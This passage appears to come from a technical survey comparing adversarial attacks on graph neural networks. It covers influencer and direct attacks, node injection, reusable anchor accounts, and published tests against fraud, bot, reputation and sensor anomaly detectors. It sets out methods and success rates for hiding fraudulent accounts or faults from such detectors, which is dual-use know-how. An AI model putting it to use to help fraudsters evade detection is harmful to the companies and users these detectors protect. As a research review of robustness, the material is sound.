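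SepAttack's lead over Nettack is little evidence of which method searches better, because both methods rank word changes by the same product. SepAttack uses the weights of the model under attack, while Nettack trains a surrogate. SepAttack also tries its change in both directions and keeps whichever does more damage. Nettack rejects words that would look out of place in the paper, which SepAttack does not check. However, SepAttack is much faster, taking about 5 milliseconds per target on Cora compared with 350 to 410 for Nettack.

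Direct attacks outperform influencer attacks by a much wider margin when the adversary changes edges instead of words. The table compares the damage from word changes with that from Nettack's edge changes in *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph*, where the influencer attacks also used all of the target's neighbours. The damage from word changes is the percentage of targets misled, and the damage from edge changes is the fall in a retrained GCN's accuracy, in percentage points.

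| Attack | Graph | Direct | Through neighbours | Neighbours' damage as a share of direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SepAttack, five words | Cora | 23.0 | 19.0 | 83% |
| SepAttack, five words | CiteSeer | 19.5 | 15.5 | 79% |
| Nettack, five words | Cora | 19.5 | 16.5 | 85% |
| Nettack, five words | CiteSeer | 10.5 | 10.0 | 95% |
| Nettack, edges | Cora | 81.1 | 27.1 | 33% |
| Nettack, edges | CiteSeer | 65.6 | 32.4 | 49% |
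| Nettack, edges | PubMed | 83.1 | 14.5 | 17% |

### Does the lead come from the target's edges?

The table suggests that direct attacks are stronger mainly because they control the target's edges, and that control over its features contributes little. In the earlier four-account chain, changing a word at the target's most influential neighbour is 87% as effective as changing one at the target itself. Edges give a larger advantage because a direct attack can replace most of the target's neighbourhood, whereas an influencer attack that is not allowed to change the target's edges has to work through its existing neighbours.

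If this explanation is right, a direct attack should gain little from also being allowed to change edges elsewhere in the graph. *Graphfool* (2021) introduces another edge attack and compares the two cases. Its unlimited attack, which could add or remove any edge, performed about as well as its direct attack, which could change only the target's edges. Both did better than its indirect attack.

Attackers should also regain most of their lost effectiveness if they can link to the target. *Graph Universal Adversarial Attacks* (Zang, Xie and colleagues, 2020) tested this on a GCN with the kind of "bad actor" attack mentioned earlier, in which the same few nodes each add or remove their edge to any chosen target. On Cora, sets of about eight nodes changed the prediction for 84% of targets on average, and one set of six changed it for 80%.

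The choice of nodes was essential, since hundreds of random nodes changed fewer than 40% of predictions. The nodes in a successful set nearly always shared a class, and almost every misled target received that class as its label. In one Cora example, the attack changed 96.5% of predictions for targets from other classes, but none for targets that already belonged to the attackers' class. Misled targets had an average of 4.3 neighbours, so eight new edges would outnumber the existing ones. On PolBlogs, where blogs have many more links, sets of about 27 nodes succeeded only 43% of the time.

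Finkelshtein and colleagues found similar evidence when they added one new node to PubMed, connected it to the target by a single edge, and optimised the new node's features. Accuracy fell to 10.1%, compared with 46.3% when they edited the target's own features. They do not say whether the new node's features had to stay within the usual limits, so looser limits may explain part of the difference.

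Features contribute to the lead in some cases. In the Single-Node tests, which changed no edges, attacking the neighbour with the fewest neighbours did 71% as much damage as a direct attack on Cora and 75% on CiteSeer, but only 39% on PubMed. SepAttack's gap may be smaller partly because it uses all the neighbours, which lets it pick the most useful words at the most influential ones.

The gap between direct and indirect attacks also depends on the model. GraphSAGE keeps a node's own representation separate from those of its neighbours. In *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph*, Nettack lowered GraphSAGE's accuracy on PubMed by 54 points when it changed the target's own edges, but by less than one point when it changed the neighbours' edges. The gap was also wide for a GCN on the Reddit graph, where the average node has about 100 neighbours. SGA, a faster attack, left 5.4% of targets correctly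 classified when it changed their own edges and 83.6% when it changed their neighbours' edges.

### Why the experiments are hard to compare

The studies differ in so many ways that their success rates cannot be ranked.

| Experiment | Attacker nodes | Permitted changes | Targets per graph | Model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonProbe | One | Features, any size, fractions allowed | 200 random combinations | Fixed |
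| Single-Node | One | Up to 14 words on Cora | 1,000 on the citation graphs | Fixed |
| SepAttack, influence mode | All neighbours | One to five words | 40, all correctly classified | Apparently fixed |
| Nettack in *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* | All neighbours | As many edges as the target has | 1,000 random | Retrained |
| Nettack's influencer tests, 2018 | Five | Target's degree plus two, words or edges | 40, all correctly classified by the surrogate | Retrained |

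Finkelshtein and colleagues also trained on fewer labels than the others did, using 140 papers from Cora (about 5% of the graph) rather than about 10%. A model trained on fewer labels may have smaller margins, which would make it easier to mislead.

Their comparison with Nettack illustrates the problem. Single-Edge lowered accuracy on CiteSeer by 20 points, from 68.5% to 48.2%, while Nettack's influencer attack lowered accuracy by 26 points in 2018, from 88% to 62%. They conclude that Single-Edge is more effective because they compare only the accuracies after the attacks. Nettack was tested against a retrained model, which is usually harder to mislead, but it had five attackers and a larger budget.

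Accuracy and success rates also measure different things. Single-Node is designed to change the model's original prediction, even if it is wrong. Correcting an error raises accuracy, so the fall in accuracy can understate how many predictions changed. SepAttack's success rate avoids this problem because all of its targets are correctly classified before the attack.

The choice of targets may matter even more. When Single-Edge could pick any edge in Cora, it changed at least 63% of the correct predictions of a GCN with fixed weights. In Ngo and colleagues' tests with fixed weights, the best single-change attack misled a GCN on only 32% of the Cora targets, which were chosen to include the nodes with the most edges. Comparisons within one experiment are safer because they vary only the attacker node and keep the targets, training data and budget the same.

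## Hijacked accounts, planted accounts and the cost of control

The 2018 attack model lets the adversary change every feature and edge of an attacker node. Adversaries rarely have that much control over a real account, and how much they have depends on how they got it. A fraudster can hijack an existing account, open a new one, or pay an account's owner to help.

### What each kind of control allows

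A hijacker with the password to a payment account can rewrite its profile and send money to anybody, but cannot change its opening date or delete past payments, because only the company can edit those records. Hijackers can change more on a social network, where they can delete posts and unfollow people. Nettack and many other attacks both add and remove edges, so their results apply better to social networks than to payment networks.

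| | Hijacked account | New account | Colluder's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | Profile and future activity | Whole profile, but no past activity | Whatever the owner agrees to change |
| Edges | New links, and deletions where the network allows them | New links only | New links and deletions, if the owner agrees |
| Consent of others | Existing contacts have already accepted it | Each contact may have to accept it | Existing contacts have already accepted it |
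| History | Real | None | Real |
| Main risk of discovery | The owner notices and complains | The company distrusts new accounts | The owner informs on the adversary |

A real history makes an account look less suspicious, but it also weakens the account's influence. Suppose a target has three partners, and one more account sends it money. In a two-layer linear GCN, a new account with no other partners has an influence of 0.221 on the target. A hijacked account with nine other partners, none of them shared with the target, has an influence of 0.039. The adversary would need five or six feature changes at the hijacked account to match the effect of one change at the new account.

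Hijacking is most useful where the target has to accept a link, as with friend requests. The adversary may then need an account that the target has already accepted, and a hijacker who takes whichever accounts have weak passwords will seldom get one. An adversary who controls a random 1% of the papers in Cora has about a 4% chance of controlling at least one neighbour of a target that has four neighbours. The chance of controlling at least one paper within two steps of the target is about 31% if the target has 37 such papers, the average number.

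### Planting a new node

Researchers call the creation of new attacker nodes node injection. If the adversary adds one node with features x, and the column e records its edges to existing nodes, the graph becomes

$$A' = \begin{bmatrix} A & e \\ e^{\top} & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad X' = \begin{bmatrix} X \\ x \end{bmatrix}.$$

Injecting a node leaves the existing entries of A and X unchanged. The 2018 rule compares tables of equal size, but it also covers injection if the new node is counted as already in the original graph, with no edges and no features. In a GCN, such a node doesn't affect any other node's score. Injection is therefore an influencer attack under the rule, even when the new node links directly to the target.

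*Non-target-specific Node Injection Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proposed NIPA, a poisoning attack that aims to lower a model's overall accuracy. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. At each step, the program picks a fake node, links it to another node and chooses a label for it. The developer then trains a model on the altered graph, including the fake labels. The attack suits a platform where users supply their own labels, but in the payment company investigators assign them.

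In *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks*, Tao, Cao and colleagues (2021) criticise this reliance on labels, because an adversary may not know how the company labels accounts. Their adversary adds a single node to the graph after training. One version of the attack, OPTI, searches for the new node's best features and edges separately for each target. With one new node and one edge, it made a GCN misclassify 100% of nodes on Reddit, 98.6% on a network of products that people buy together, and 95.0% on CiteSeer. Another version, G-NIA, trains a separate model to generate the new node. Once trained, it is about 500 times faster than OPTI, and it reached 99.9% on Reddit and 98.8% on the product network.

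These rates include nodes that the model already misclassified on the clean graph. The limits on features were also loose, since on graphs with continuous features the attack could choose any values between the lowest and highest in the data. *GAIM* used a similar limit on Reddit and suggests that the wide range explains why its attack did so much damage there. A new account in a payment network could not combine extreme values so freely, since it cannot, for example, have ten years of payments on its first day.

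### Is it realistic to edit an existing node?

Sun and colleagues argue that to change existing links on Facebook or Twitter, an adversary must either break into the database or manipulate members into changing their links. Tao and colleagues also reject the single-node attack of Finkelshtein and colleagues as unrealistic, because modifying an existing node requires "high authority". This objection is sound against attacks that can alter any edge in the graph, such as a friendship between two strangers, but much weaker against adversaries who edit only accounts they can log in to. In Finkelshtein and colleagues' example, a Twitter user writes a post, which every user has the authority to do.

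The case for injection also assumes that new accounts are easy to open. Sun and colleagues give the example of an adversary who signs up fake accounts on a financial platform to change the predicted risk levels of real users. That is plausible if an email address is enough to register. If the company checks identity documents, buying or stealing an established account may be easier than opening a new one.

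Sun and colleagues also assume that real users tend to accept friend requests because they want social influence. NIPA is designed to lower overall accuracy, so a link to anyone who accepts is useful. An attacker with a particular target needs that person, or someone close to them, to accept. The assumption matters less where links need no consent, as with payments or citations. In a network of products, a seller can list a new item, but it is linked to another item only when customers buy both.

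Injection is arguably more discreet than hijacking, at least on a small scale. Tao and colleagues point out that users and detection systems are unlikely to notice one extra follower, whereas a sudden group of new followers stands out. A hijacker has to change an account whose owner may be watching it.

Neither method is more realistic in general. Lan and Yuan (2026), in *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks*, state the condition for injection more carefully, as an adversary who can create new entities but cannot modify historical records. That condition fits both a fraudster with a new payment account and a hijacker who can add payments but not delete them. Both sides argue mainly from plausibility. Data on how many accounts fraudsters steal, buy and open on a particular platform would be better evidence about that platform.

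### Few nodes, no hubs and no view of the model

Some researchers let the adversary edit existing nodes but restrict which ones. *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Ma, Ding and Mei, 2020) assumes that an adversary on a social network controls a few bot accounts and cannot hack celebrities. In the paper's tests, the adversary chooses at most 1% of the nodes (27 papers in Cora) and cannot choose any of the 10% or 30% with the most edges. The adversary sees the graph but not the model's weights or predictions, and makes the same change to the features of every chosen node.

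The goal is to lower overall accuracy, so the adversary wants nodes that influence many others. Ma and colleagues first added up each node's random-walk influence on all nodes and picked the nodes with the highest totals. This increased the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its probabilities are, but caused few extra misclassifications. Pushing an already misclassified node further raises the loss without adding an error. Their improved method treats a node as misled once the adversary controls any of the 30 nodes with the most influence on it. After each choice, the method stops counting nodes it already treats as misled and excludes the chosen node's neighbours from later choices.

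In 2021, Ma and colleagues derived a similar method from the threshold rule, by which the model misclassifies node j when the attackers' total influence on it exceeds a threshold $\theta_j$. The adversary then wants to maximise

$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\sum_{i \in \mathcal{A}} B_{ji} > \theta_j\right],$$

where $B_{ji}$ is the influence of node i on node j, and the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This is a version of influence maximisation, a problem from research on social networks. In that problem, a company might give free samples to a few people so that as many others as possible adopt a product, and each person adopts it once enough influence reaches them. Here the spread stops after one step, because a misclassified node does not mislead others. The problem is still NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that solves every case.

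The adversary also cannot see the thresholds, because they depend on the model's margins. One solution is to assume that they are spread evenly between −b and a. The expected number of misclassified nodes is then

$$\frac{1}{a+b} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \left(\min\left(\sum_{i \in \mathcal{A}} B_{ji},\ a\right) + b\right).$$

The minimum limits the credit for influencing any one node to a. Suppose a is 0.01, the value used in the experiments. One account has an influence of 0.05 on each of 10 nodes, for a total of 0.5, and another has an influence of 0.01 on each of 40 nodes, for a total of 0.4. With the limit, their scores are 0.1 and 0.4, so the adversary should take the second account even though its total is smaller. An extra account never adds more to a large set than to a smaller set within it, so choosing the best account at each step achieves at least 63% of the largest possible gain in the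 expected number.

The table shows a GCN's accuracy when the adversary controls 1% of the nodes and cannot use the top 10% by degree.

| How the adversary chooses nodes | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.5% | 75.0% | 85.7% |
| At random | 77.6% | 69.7% | 79.1% |
| Highest permitted degree | 73.4% | 63.9% | 73.2% |
| Largest total influence | 75.7% | 69.5% | 78.1% |
| Improved method of 2020 | 70.0% | 60.5% | 70.4% |
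| Limited influence, 2021 | 68.8% | 60.7% | 69.5% |

The adversary in the 2020 experiments knew slightly more than the description suggests, because the researchers used the attacked model's own gradients, averaged over all nodes, to decide which 2% of features to change and in which direction. They argue that the averaged gradients stand in for common knowledge about the task. The 2021 experiments used 20 separately trained GCNs instead.

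Later tests cast doubt on how much choosing the nodes carefully achieves by itself. In *GAIM*'s experiments, the 2021 method lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora only from 86.3% to 83.5%, while choosing nodes at random lowered it to 82.6%. GAIM, which also tailors the feature changes to each attacker node, lowered it to 67.6%. When GAIM made the same changes at every node, accuracy fell only to 77.7%, so tailoring accounts for about half of its effect.

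None of these methods is designed to change one particular prediction. With a single target, the sum over j has only one term, and the adversary should take the permitted accounts with the most influence on that target. Excluding hubs hardly restricts such an adversary, who would seldom choose one anyway. Limiting access to accounts near the target would restrict the adversary much more.

### Attacker nodes that work on any target

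An adversary with many targets can save effort by reusing the same accounts, which Zang and colleagues call "bad actors". Their algorithm finds these accounts, also called anchor nodes, by going through the labelled nodes one by one. If the current anchors do not yet make the model misclassify a node, the algorithm calculates the smallest adjustment that would, allowing fractional edges. After each round, it keeps only the nodes whose value exceeds one half.

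Much of the effect comes from choosing anchors of the same class. Eight random nodes from one class changed 63% of predictions on Cora. The eight that the model assigned to a class most confidently changed 80%, compared with 84% for the full algorithm. An adversary might therefore succeed with a few typical members of a class, without running a search. Anchors chosen to attack a GCN also worked on other models, changing 85% of predictions by a graph attention network and 86% by DeepWalk.

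*A Targeted Universal Attack on Graph Convolutional Network* (Dai, Zhu and Luo, 2020) combines existing and planted nodes. The adversary controls three existing nodes of the class they want the model to predict, and links two blank fake nodes to each. The attack then switches on the fake nodes' features one at a time, adding whichever feature most helps to mislead the model about a sample of nodes from other classes. Afterwards, the adversary links the three existing nodes to any target. The model gave targets the chosen class in 83% of cases on average. The existing nodes' features never change, so a colluder would only have to agree to a few links.

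*GUAP* (2023) uses planted nodes as the anchors, so the adversary does not have to modify any existing node or edge. The attack is also meant to leave every other node's prediction unchanged.

### Counting accounts

In the thesis *Multifaceted Anchor Nodes Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, Zhu (2024) argues that most research on edge attacks ignores the cost of buying or hijacking accounts. Zhu counts the accounts needed for each target separately from the total needed for all targets, which can be far larger. In Zang and colleagues' tests, FGA, an attack that chooses new nodes for each target, changed 90% of predictions on Cora with eight nodes per target, but it used 1,406 different nodes across all targets, more than half of the graph.

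Zhu's own attack trains two sets of anchors and a small GNN that selects the set to use against each target. The table shows the percentage of a GCN's predictions on Cora that each attack changed.

| Attack | Five accounts per target | Ten accounts per target | 20 accounts for all targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGA, new accounts for each target | 95.0% | 98.6% | No usable result |
| One set of existing accounts (Zang and colleagues) | 77.4% | 85.8% | 88.8% |
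| One set of planted accounts (*GUAP*) | 75.3% | 86.2% | 89.3% |
| Two sets of existing accounts (Zhu) | 93.8% | 94.3% | 94.3% |

Planted and existing accounts did about equally well when the adversary used a single set. A second set improved the results considerably, but a third added less than one percentage point. A single set more likely fails because of the targets' class than because of their distance from it. Zang and colleagues found that anchors almost never mislead the model about targets of their own class, and a second set from another class could cover those targets. Zhu suggests that many targets are too far from a single set, but this is an unlikely reason because anchors link directly to the target.

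The attack was far less effective on a Facebook network whose members have 44 links on average. With ten accounts per target, it changed only 27% of predictions. It changed 88% with 200 accounts in total, but it then altered 100 links at each target, which would be easy to notice.

Reusing accounts helps an adversary who attacks many targets, such as a criminal selling the service. An adversary with only one target would do better to choose accounts specially for it. But the experiments restore the clean graph before each attack, whereas a real adversary's links would accumulate. Counting its self-edge, an anchor with three partners of its own has degree 5 after linking to one target and 104 after linking to 100, so the weight of its edge to each target falls by a factor of about 4.6.

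Reuse also makes the accounts easier to detect. If the same eight accounts link to 100 targets, they form a group with 800 links among 108 nodes, or 7.4 links per node. If each target has its own eight accounts, each group has only 0.9 links per node. FRAUDAR searches for this kind of density, so it would most easily find the attack that needs the fewest accounts.

Zhu counts accounts without pricing them, so a dormant account counts the same as a well-known customer's. The count also omits the cost of replacing accounts that the company closes.

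### One new account and a limited number of queries

In July 2026, Lan and Yuan tested an adversary who plants one account with a single edge to the target. The adversary cannot see the model's weights and can only submit an altered graph and observe the model's scores. The attack, TIRBA, chooses the planted account's features by reinforcement learning, with a reward for lowering the model's confidence in its original prediction. To narrow the search, it steers these features towards the average for the class that the model ranks second for the target.

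The table shows the percentage of targets that a GCN misclassified. G²A2C is an earlier attack that also uses reinforcement learning.

| Injected node | Cora | CiteSeer | Cora-ML | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 31.6% | 21.5% | 23.7% |
| Random | 23.7% | 37.0% | 22.8% | 62.8% |
| G²A2C | 33.1% | 53.7% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| TIRBA | 63.8% | 74.0% | 58.9% | 88.8% |

TIRBA raised the error rate by 37 to 65 percentage points. On PubMed, a random new node already raised it by 39 points, so the search contributed less than half of the increase. Across four types of model, TIRBA's misclassification rates ranged from 47% to 94%. The features can take fractional values, and the attack penalizes large totals instead of capping them, so some planted nodes may not correspond to any real paper.

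Lan and Yuan describe the queries as limited but do not give a number, so it is hard to judge how much effort the attack takes. On a live payment network, the attacker would have to edit the planted account and wait for the company to score the target again for each query. TIRBA also requires the model's probabilities, whereas a fraudster might learn only whether a payment went through.

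## Tests on fraud detectors, sensor networks and intrusion detectors

Zügner and colleagues explained influencer attacks with the example of a fraudster who hijacks accounts, but they ran their experiments on scientific papers and political blogs. Other researchers have since attacked models that detect fake reviews, insurance fraud, social media bots, faulty sensors and malicious network traffic. The roles of target and attacker differ between these systems.

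| System | Attacker nodes | Target | What the adversary knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, reviews and insurance claims | New articles, reviews or claims | A fraud gang's existing ones | The graph and some labels |
| Email and Facebook accounts | Dozens of new accounts | 100 malicious accounts | The graph and at least some of the detector's training labels |
| Twitter accounts | One new bot | One existing bot | The public network |
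| Water and air-quality sensors | A few ordinary sensors | One guarded sensor | The graph, all readings and the detector's alarms |
| Company networks | Compromised computers | Their own malicious connections | That the company uses a GNN |

None of these tests has the adversary hijack an honest person's account to change the prediction for someone else's. The fraudsters and bot operators plant new nodes, and only the sensor and network studies involve taking over existing ones. Almost all the attacks try to shield the target from detection. Of the studies in the table, only the sensor study also covers attacks that make a normal target look suspicious.

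### Fraud gangs that plant nodes

Choi, Kim and Whang (2025), in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, consider a gang that already has fraudulent nodes in the graph and adds new ones so that the detector classifies the old ones as honest. For example, people who have posted fake reviews could post more to change how the detector classifies the earlier ones. The detector's weights stay fixed and the gang cannot see them, so it plans the attack on a surrogate model.

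The attack, MonTi, first selects up to 128 existing nodes within two steps of the targets. A transformer, the kind of neural network used in language models, then processes the targets, the selected nodes and the new nodes together, and produces the features and edges of all the new nodes at once. Every new node connects to at least one target and can also connect to other targets, selected nodes or other new nodes.

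| Graph | Nodes | Share that are fraudulent | Average targets per gang | Average new nodes per gang | Average new edges per gang |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GossipCop-S | 16,488 news articles | 24% | 11.6 | 52 | 2,356 |
| YelpChi | 45,900 reviews | 15% | 4.9 | 25 | 2,120 |
| LifeIns | 122,792 insurance claims | 1% | 5.5 | 19 | 130 |

A gang here is a group of related fraudulent nodes, such as fake articles that the same user tweeted or fake reviews of one product from the same month. For LifeIns, experts at the insurance company grouped the claims. The budgets are large, since for the average gang the attacker adds three to five new nodes for every node they want to protect.

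### Ordinary GNNs and detectors built for fraud

Fraudsters often link to honest nodes to hide, which weakens models that rely on homophily. Researchers have therefore built GNNs for fraud detection. CARE-GNN and PC-GNN select neighbours based on their similarity to the node. GAGA groups neighbours by their known labels and puts unlabelled ones, including any newly planted nodes, in a separate group.

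The table shows the percentage of targets that each model misclassified before and after MonTi's attack. For the three ordinary GNNs, the surrogate was a separately trained model of the same type. For the three fraud detectors, it was a GCN, which is more realistic because a gang would probably not know which detector the company uses.

| Model | GossipCop-S | YelpChi | LifeIns |
|---|---|---|---|
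| GCN | 46.7% → 92.6% | 87.1% → 92.2% | 27.7% → 99.5% |
| GraphSAGE | 26.0% → 97.1% | 43.8% → 65.3% | 13.7% → 61.0% |
| Graph attention network | 11.3% → 94.3% | 35.1% → 93.3% | 16.8% → 100% |
| CARE-GNN | 48.0% → 88.4% | 29.8% → 55.6% | 16.4% → 18.6% |
| PC-GNN | 55.6% → 89.4% | 59.1% → 94.2% | 16.2% → 19.8% |
| GAGA | 21.7% → 41.3% | 28.0% → 29.6% | 15.7% → 27.3% |

On the insurance claims, the attack raised the error rates of ordinary GNNs by 47 to 83 percentage points, but those of the fraud detectors by only 2 to 12. The fraud detectors did much worse on the news articles, where CARE-GNN and PC-GNN misclassified almost 90% of the targets. Choi and colleagues suggest that the news graph is easier to attack because it is denser and has larger gangs. Its features are also continuous, so the attack can choose any value between the lowest and highest in the data, whereas the insurance claims'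 features are discrete.

Some of the error rates were high before the attack. The GCN had already classified 87% of the YelpChi targets as honest, so its 92% afterwards is little evidence of the attack's effect. The averages also give more weight to larger gangs, and in GossipCop-S the gangs overlap. Its 2,438 gangs average at least eight articles each, but there are only 3,898 fake articles, so a typical fake article belongs to several gangs and is counted several times in the average.

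MonTi sometimes did better when the attacker knew less about the detector. On YelpChi, planning the attack on a separately trained CARE-GNN raised the target CARE-GNN's error rate to only 31.9%, compared with 55.6% when the surrogate was a GCN. For PC-GNN, the figures were 69.9% and 94.2%. Both detectors make yes-or-no choices about which neighbours to use, which may give the attack misleading gradients. Testing only matching surrogates would therefore have overestimated how robust these detectors are.

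### Large gangs and large budgets

Choi and colleagues conclude that fraud detectors are especially vulnerable to large gangs. They measured a gang's size by counting its members and their direct neighbours. In GossipCop-S, the attack raised CARE-GNN's error rate from 48% to 59% for gangs of up to 10 nodes, and from 55% to 99% for gangs of more than 1,000.

However, larger gangs had larger budgets. Under the paper's formula, the smallest gangs could add one new node and the largest at least 50, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of a gang's size from that of its budget. The results for the smallest gangs are more relevant to a fraudster with a single spare account. For these gangs, adding one node raised the three fraud detectors' error rates by 7 to 12 percentage points. By contrast, MonTi raised a GCN's error rate on PubMed from 24% to 85% by adding one node with one edge.

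The new nodes' features did not always need careful design. When the researchers copied them from random existing articles, CARE-GNN and PC-GNN still misclassified 78% of the targets. GAGA misclassified only 26%, close to its original 22%. A gang could therefore use copies of real articles to mislead the first two detectors, if it could place the copies well.

The attacks hardly affected other predictions. CARE-GNN's error rate on the remaining test articles was 18.7% before and after the attacks. PoisonProbe often caused a dozen extra errors, but a company would not notice MonTi's attack by monitoring overall accuracy.

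### Edges that a fraudster cannot choose freely

MonTi chooses each edge separately, which a real gang often could not do. In YelpChi, two reviews share an edge if they come from the same user, give the same product the same star rating, or review the same product in the same month. A new four-star review of a restaurant therefore shares an edge with every other four-star review of that restaurant, whether or not this helps the gang. In GossipCop-S, two articles share an edge only if several users tweeted both. The average new article in the attack has about 45 edges, so the gang would need several accounts to tweet it along with all the right existing articles.

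*When Is a Relation Worth Trusting?* (Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim, 2026) includes more realistic changes, in which a fraudster alters an underlying fact, such as who wrote a review, and all the edges that depend on it change together. It also assigns a different cost to each type of edge. Creating edges by reviewing a popular product costs almost nothing, while reusing an old account is expensive.

In the study's attack model, each fraudulent node changes its own edges, so the attacks are direct. The study compared graph-based detectors with versions of the same detectors that used only each node's own features. Under attack, the graph-based versions did worse in 58 of 90 settings across six graphs. The costs are hypothetical, so the result doesn't show how often a real company would do better by ignoring its graph.

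The same study identifies a weakness in nodes that have no edges of a certain type. In YelpChi, 82% of fraudulent reviews have no edge to another review by the same user. If a detector averages over such edges, the first one the adversary adds determines the whole average, whereas a tenth edge added to a review that already has nine contributes only a tenth of it.

### Fake accounts and reputation scores

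Some detectors find malicious accounts without a neural network or any account features. Xu, Du and Zeng (2020), in *Attacking Graph-Based Classification without Changing Existing Connections*, attacked one called LinLBP, which spreads reputation scores through the graph. It belongs to a family of methods that companies have used to find fraudulent users and malware. In the experiments, known malicious accounts started with a score of 0.4, known honest ones with −0.4, the adversary's new accounts with 0.1 (slightly suspicious) and all others with 0. LinLBP then repeatedly updates the scores using

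$$p_u = q_u + w \sum_{v \in N(u)} p_v,$$

where $q_u$ is account u's starting score, N(u) is the set of its neighbours and w is the weight of each edge, here 0.01. When the scores stop changing, LinLBP classifies accounts with positive scores as malicious.

The adversary creates new accounts and links each to some honest accounts and some targets. The honest neighbours lower the new account's score, which lowers the targets' scores. If a new account has too few links to targets, it barely affects them. If it has too many, LinLBP classifies the new account itself as malicious, and its links then raise the targets' scores. The attack worked best when about 40% to 50% of each new account's links led to targets.

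The researchers tested the attack on a network of Enron email addresses and a network of Facebook users, with 100 random malicious accounts as targets. On Enron, adding 90 new accounts with 40 links each made LinLBP classify every target and every new account as honest. On Facebook, the attack made LinLBP misclassify at most half of the targets.

The difference probably comes from how many neighbours accounts already had. In the Enron attack, 90 new accounts with 20 links each to the targets gave the average target 18 new neighbours, while the average account in the graph already had 11. The average Facebook account had 44, and the researchers allowed each existing account at most 20 links from new ones. This limit also made very large attacks less effective, because once the most useful honest accounts had reached it, further new accounts had to link to less useful ones. With 130 or more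 new accounts, some versions of the Facebook attack failed for every target.

In most of these tests, the adversary knew the edge weight and all of LinLBP's training labels. An adversary who knew only 40% of the labels and assumed an edge weight three times too large could still use 50 new accounts to mislead LinLBP about 80% of the Enron targets.

The malicious accounts in both networks were artificial. The original data contained only honest accounts, and the malicious half of each graph was a copy of these accounts and their links. Real malicious accounts may link to others differently, which could make them easier or harder to shield.

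### One bot hiding another

In *My Brother Helps Me*, Wang, Nie and colleagues (2023) tested an attack that needs only one new account. The adversary runs a bot on Twitter and creates a second bot, with a single link, to hide the first. The attack succeeds fully only if the detector classifies both bots as human. The adversary can collect data on the public network but knows nothing about the detector, so they plan the attack on a surrogate model.

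The attack builds on G-NIA, the method by Tao and colleagues that generates a new node for each target. G-NIA outputs a list of numbers in the model's internal format, which can't be entered into a Twitter profile, so Wang and colleagues added a step that converts them into a description, tweets and other account details. Across two Twitter datasets and four types of GNN, the attack hid the target in more than 73% of cases, and the detectors caught fewer than 13% of the new bots.

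If the new bot links to the target, nobody else has to accept the link, because the same person runs both accounts. The account details, which include the number of followers and days active, are less realistic. The attack keeps such values within limits based on human users, but a new account cannot have years of activity, and the attacker would have to get followers for it.

In *RoBCtrl*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier attacks for letting the adversary change any node or edge. In their model, the adversary controls a few bots and can change only the links between them and other users. Some of the bots already exist in the data, which makes this closer to the hijacked-accounts example, though the adversary doesn't steal them from honest owners. Others are new accounts with slightly altered copies of real users' profiles.

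A reinforcement learning program decides which bots should link to which targets. It receives a reward of 1 when a surrogate misclassifies the target and −1 when it does not. Using a surrogate avoids the many queries TIRBA might otherwise need, which could lead the platform to suspend the bots.

### A guarded sensor

Influencer attacks suit an adversary who cannot reach the target. In a water treatment plant, for example, the operators may guard the most important sensors but leave others exposed. *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (Xaviar and Ardakanian, 2025) presents BETA, an attack designed for this situation. The adversary can alter the readings of a few other sensors but cannot change the target's readings or any edges.

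They tested BETA on two detectors, GDN and its extension TopoGDN. GDN learns which sensors are related and predicts each sensor's next reading from recent readings across its neighbourhood. It then compares the prediction $\hat{x}_i$ with the actual reading $x_i$ and raises an alarm for sensor i if

$$\frac{|x_i - \hat{x}_i| - \text{median}}{\text{interquartile range}} > \lambda.$$

The median and interquartile range describe the sensor's typical prediction errors, and λ is a fixed threshold. BETA changes the prediction $\hat{x}_i$ but not the reading $x_i$. The adversary has to move the prediction towards an abnormal reading to hide a fault, or away from a normal reading to cause a false alarm.

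The adversary first trains a surrogate on past readings and the detector's decisions about the target. BETA then uses an explanation method, GAFExplainer, to find the edges that most affect the surrogate's decision. The sensors at the ends of these edges become candidates. If there are more candidates than the budget allows, BETA keeps those with the highest eigenvector centrality, a score that is high for nodes whose neighbours also have high scores. Finally, it adjusts the chosen sensors' readings in ten small steps to increase the surrogate's error. No reading may change by more than a tenth of the sensor's range.

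The table shows each detector's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies that the detector finds. Both attacks altered five sensors.

| Detector | Data | No attack | Random attack | BETA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | SJVAir, 41 air-quality sensors | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| GDN | SWaT, 51 devices in a water treatment testbed | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| GDN | WADI, 127 devices in a water distribution testbed | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
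| TopoGDN | SJVAir | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| TopoGDN | SWaT | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| TopoGDN | WADI | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

The paper reports average falls of 50.45% for GDN and 36.07% for TopoGDN. These figures are percentage points, and the average falls relative to the original scores are about 57% and 41%.

The random attack replaced the readings of five random sensors with arbitrary values from the normal range, so its changes could be much larger than BETA's. It lowered GDN's score by 38 points on average, which suggests that GDN performs poorly under almost any disturbance. It lowered TopoGDN's score by only 8 points, so the TopoGDN results are better evidence that BETA's choices matter.

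Altering even one sensor could have a large effect. On the air-quality data, GDN's decisions about the target were correct 86% of the time without an attack, 50% when BETA altered one sensor and 25% when it altered six. Altering every sensor except the target lowered accuracy only slightly more, to 23%. Altering one sensor had a smaller effect in the water systems, where accuracy fell from 84% to 68% on SWaT and from 90% to 88% on WADI.

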